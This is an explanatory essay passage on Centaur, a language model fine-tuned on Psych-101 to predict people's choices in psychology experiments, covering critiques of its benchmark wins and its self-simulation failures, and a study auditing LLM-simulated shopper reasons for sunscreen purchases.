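Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. The text gives the instructions and then describes every trial, for example which of two slot machines a participant chose and how many points she won. The collection, called Psych-101, includes experiments on gambling, memory, learning and planning.

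They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on this text. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters, 0.15% as many as it already had. The training scored only predictions of participants' responses and took about five days on one graphics processor. It never required Centaur to represent a utility, a belief or a memory limit.

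The main test used a tenth of the participants, who were held out of the training data. Before each choice, Centaur takes as input the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, and gives a probability to each possible response. Its score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the participant's actual response, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and a collection of cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task, scored 0.56. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

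The table converts these scores into typical probabilities. For example, 0.44 becomes exp(−0.44) = 64%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | No comparison |

The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but left the task the same. Psych-101 had experiments with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It had no studies of logical reasoning, and Binz and colleagues did not know how to build a cognitive model that could apply what it learned from other tasks to such studies.

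Part of Centaur's lead may come from how the models were compared. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately and then predict her remaining choices. In the comparison with Centaur, the cognitive models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to, while Centaur could adapt to each new person by reading her earlier choices.

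### Predicting answers without the question

People's choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task. If participants repeated their last choice 80% of the time, a rule based only on that tendency would give their choices a typical probability of 61%, which is higher than the cognitive models' average in the table.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text contained no task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the history of choices.

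Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They deleted the instructions in one version and replaced them with an instruction to always answer J in another. Centaur still beat the cognitive models in all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models in two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

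The instruction to answer J is weak evidence for this. Centaur is meant to predict what participants chose, and the rest of the text shows that they gave other answers too, so a sensible person making the same predictions would also ignore the instruction. Deleting the task instructions still leaves a lot of information about the task. In a task about planting trees, for example, one remaining line shows that the participant pressed J, got no points, and would have got 50 if she had accepted the tree. The version with only the choices is more convincing, because it removes all information about the task.

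Centaur predicted best with the original text in every task, so it did use some of what Liu and Ding removed. When Hughes reported on the study in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about it from the website Live Science.

### Simulating a participant from start to finish

A program can predict each next choice well and still be unable to simulate a person. Suppose a woman plays one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays another 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But if the rule generates every choice after the first, it never switches machines.

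Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the text. In the horizon task, participants choose between two slot machines either once or six times after some practice. Exploring the less familiar machine is worthwhile only if they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur won an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored about as much as people did.

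Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and got a less favourable result for Centaur. People explore more when they have six choices than when they have one, and they choose the better machine more often as they go on. Centaur did neither to a comparable degree. The two studies measured different things, so Centaur may have matched people's average winnings without matching how they changed from one choice to the next. But the task was designed to measure the effect of the horizon, and the two studies' results conflict on that effect.

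In a second task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 choices. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama. But when each model played on its own, Llama adapted to the swap more normally, and in some runs Centaur never changed machines. The comparison data came from a standard learning model, not from people, so this result is stronger evidence of a failure to adapt than of a difference from humans.

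The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this task. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and when Centaur played by itself, it made many more errors than people did.

### Remembering 256 digits

Human participants also have limits that Centaur lacks. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article in *Science* by O'Grady (2025), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, which no person can do.

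Psych-101 includes tests of memory for digits, so Centaur's training data had examples of people forgetting them. But a language model can copy the whole list from its input, and Centaur's training encouraged forgetting only where the recorded participants forgot. The simulated users in the T-maze have memory that decays at a stated rate, so they would forget most of a 256-digit list even if no experiment had ever used one.

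Answering a what-if question about capacity, such as whether people could follow longer instructions, requires a simulated participant that fails where people fail. Bowers's tests show that Centaur's success on ordinary lists doesn't come from a limit that also applies to longer ones. The tests are extreme, though, and don't show that Centaur is wrong about a list of eight or nine digits.

### Using a predictor to look for an explanation

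Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works differently inside. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the tests in *Nature* were not severe enough to show whether Centaur reproduces the effects that matter to psychological theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it has no proposed mechanism and could probably learn any data with some regularity.

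Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games 64% of the time, but those of an artificial player only 35% of the time. This doesn't answer the last objection, because Centaur had trained on people, and the objection is about how well it would have done after training on the artificial player.

A similar disagreement concerns planning. In the two-step task with the spaceships, some people plan using what they know about where each ship usually goes, and others tend to repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur's simulated participants show about the same mixture. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts this similarity but objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where the first choice will lead.

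The best reply to these critics is an example of how Centaur can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts recommended each one. Some experts were right more often than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. It proposed that people choose the product with more recommendations and break ties by following the most accurate expert.

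They turned this description into a formal model and measured its fit with AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The proposed strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the strategy left some predictable behaviour unexplained. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer recommendations because a better expert favoured it. A model that takes a weighted average of the two rules scored 71.7, which is about as good as Centaur, and its workings are easy to understand.

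The researchers used Centaur to learn how much of the behaviour was predictable and where to look for what the simpler model missed. The simpler model provides the explanation, but it is still incomplete. A participant may rely on the best expert because she trusts him more, or because checking all four is tiring. Both explanations could fit the same choices but lead to different predictions about what she would do if a shop added up the evidence for her.

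### When a predictor can answer a what-if question

A model that only predicts choices is most reliable when a change resembles differences in its training data. Centaur was trained on tasks with two slot machines and with more than three, so adding a third machine stayed within the range of its training data. The magic carpet version changed only the task's story. Likewise, a canteen that has recorded lunches at many prices can predict the effect of a price in between without separating diners' tastes from how precisely they choose.

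How the differences in the data arose also matters. Some employees in Handel and Kolstad's records knew that both health plans covered the same doctors, and a program trained on those records could correctly predict how often they chose the high-deductible plan. It might then predict the same rate for the other employees once a letter had told them about the doctors. That prediction would be wrong if the others had no interest in the plan to begin with, and checking the program's accuracy on the original records would not reveal the error. Psychology experiments avoid much of this problem when researchers assign participants to conditions at random.

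The predictor is least reliable when a change alters what people know or can do in a way that nobody has recorded. For the longer-lasting bus engines, the analyst could report a range of replacement rates by using a structural model, which is built to forecast untried policies. A program trained only on the manager's old decisions may give a single rate without indicating that other rates also fit the data.

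Centaur is in a slightly different position, because Llama was trained on a large amount of text before it was fine-tuned on experiments. That text may describe how people react to a change that Psych-101 doesn't cover. This could help Centaur predict what people would do if they could write down the digits they have to remember, but a user can't easily tell whether the prediction comes from relevant evidence or is a plausible guess.

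More varied data would make a predictor useful for a wider range of questions. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that the researchers plan to quadruple the training data and include a broader range of people, since most current participants are educated Westerners. Binz also told Whalen that other researchers need to validate the model.

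We can use an accurate predictive model to answer what-if questions about changes like those in its data without separating a person's goals from their cognitive limits. For other changes, someone has to decide which features of the person will stay the same, and goals and limits are the usual candidates.

### Asking simulated shoppers for their reasons

A language model can also give reasons when asked, and these might explain the choices it predicts. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, so they could ask a simulated shopper both whether she would buy a product and why. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested whether the simulated reasons match those of real shoppers.

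Ninety-four women in India saw descriptions of three sunscreens: an Ayurvedic one for 499 rupees, a dermatologist's for 699 and a Korean one for 1,299. Each woman rated how likely she was to buy each product and then wrote why, which gave 282 ratings with reasons. The analysis uses five main variables.

| Symbol | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| D | The woman | Age, type of city, personality |
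| K | Her experience with sunscreen | How often she uses it, trust in its claims |
| X | The product | Price, origin, evidence that it works |
| Z | Her reasons | Worth the price, doubts the evidence |
| Y | Her intention to buy | A rating from 1 to 5 |

Z covers seven kinds of reason. Each gets +1 if a woman mentions it in favour of buying, −1 if she mentions it against buying and 0 if she doesn't mention it. Language models assigned these scores from the women's written answers without seeing their ratings.

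Pandey and Jajoo first predicted the ratings of women whose data they had held back. With D, K and X alone, the predictions were wrong by an average of 0.863 points. Adding the women's own reasons reduced the average error to 0.625. Pandey and Jajoo don't claim that the reasons caused the ratings, and the improvement doesn't prove it, because each woman wrote her reasons after giving the rating and may have been justifying it.

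They then kept the prediction formula the same and replaced the human reasons with simulated ones. A language model received D, K, X and the list of possible reasons, and had to infer Z. They tested it on 30 difficult cases.

| Reasons used in the formula | Average error in the rating |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Human reasons shuffled between cases | 1.85 |
| Simulated | 2.28 |

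The predictions were worse with the simulated reasons than with no reasons. The simulated reasons included about 63% of the reasons the women had given, but only 21% of the simulated reasons matched the women's. The model tended to repeat the product's selling points. For instance, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, whereas a simulated shopper might list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy.

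Inferring an individual woman's reasons from D, K and X may have been close to impossible, because they predict the ratings poorly. But a cautious simulator would then have left most reasons at 0, which would have given better predictions than the actual simulator's confident list. The study covers only 30 difficult cases and one type of product, so it can't show how often simulated reasons fail in general.

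Giving the simulator more information did not fully solve the problem. In another version, a language model read what each woman had written about the other two sunscreens, then answered as a sceptic, as an enthusiast and as someone in between. One of the three answers was often close to her real rating. But when Pandey and Jajoo tried to pick that answer using information available in advance, they did little better than by averaging all three.

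A wrong reason can do harm even when the predicted rating is right. Suppose a simulated shopper gives the Korean sunscreen a 2, just as a real woman does, and complains about the price. If the real woman's objection is that she doesn't believe the evidence, cutting the price to 699 rupees will not persuade her to buy it. The reason the simulator gives is also a prediction, of what a shopper would write, so it needs to be tested separately from the rating.

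The company could first lower the price in the product description and see whether the simulated rating rises. If it doesn't, the price wasn't keeping the simulated rating low. Pandey and Jajoo similarly changed a reason from −1 to +1 in their formula, and the predicted rating rose. This shows only that the formula is consistent with the coding. To find out whether price matters to customers, the company would have to offer the lower price to a random half of them.
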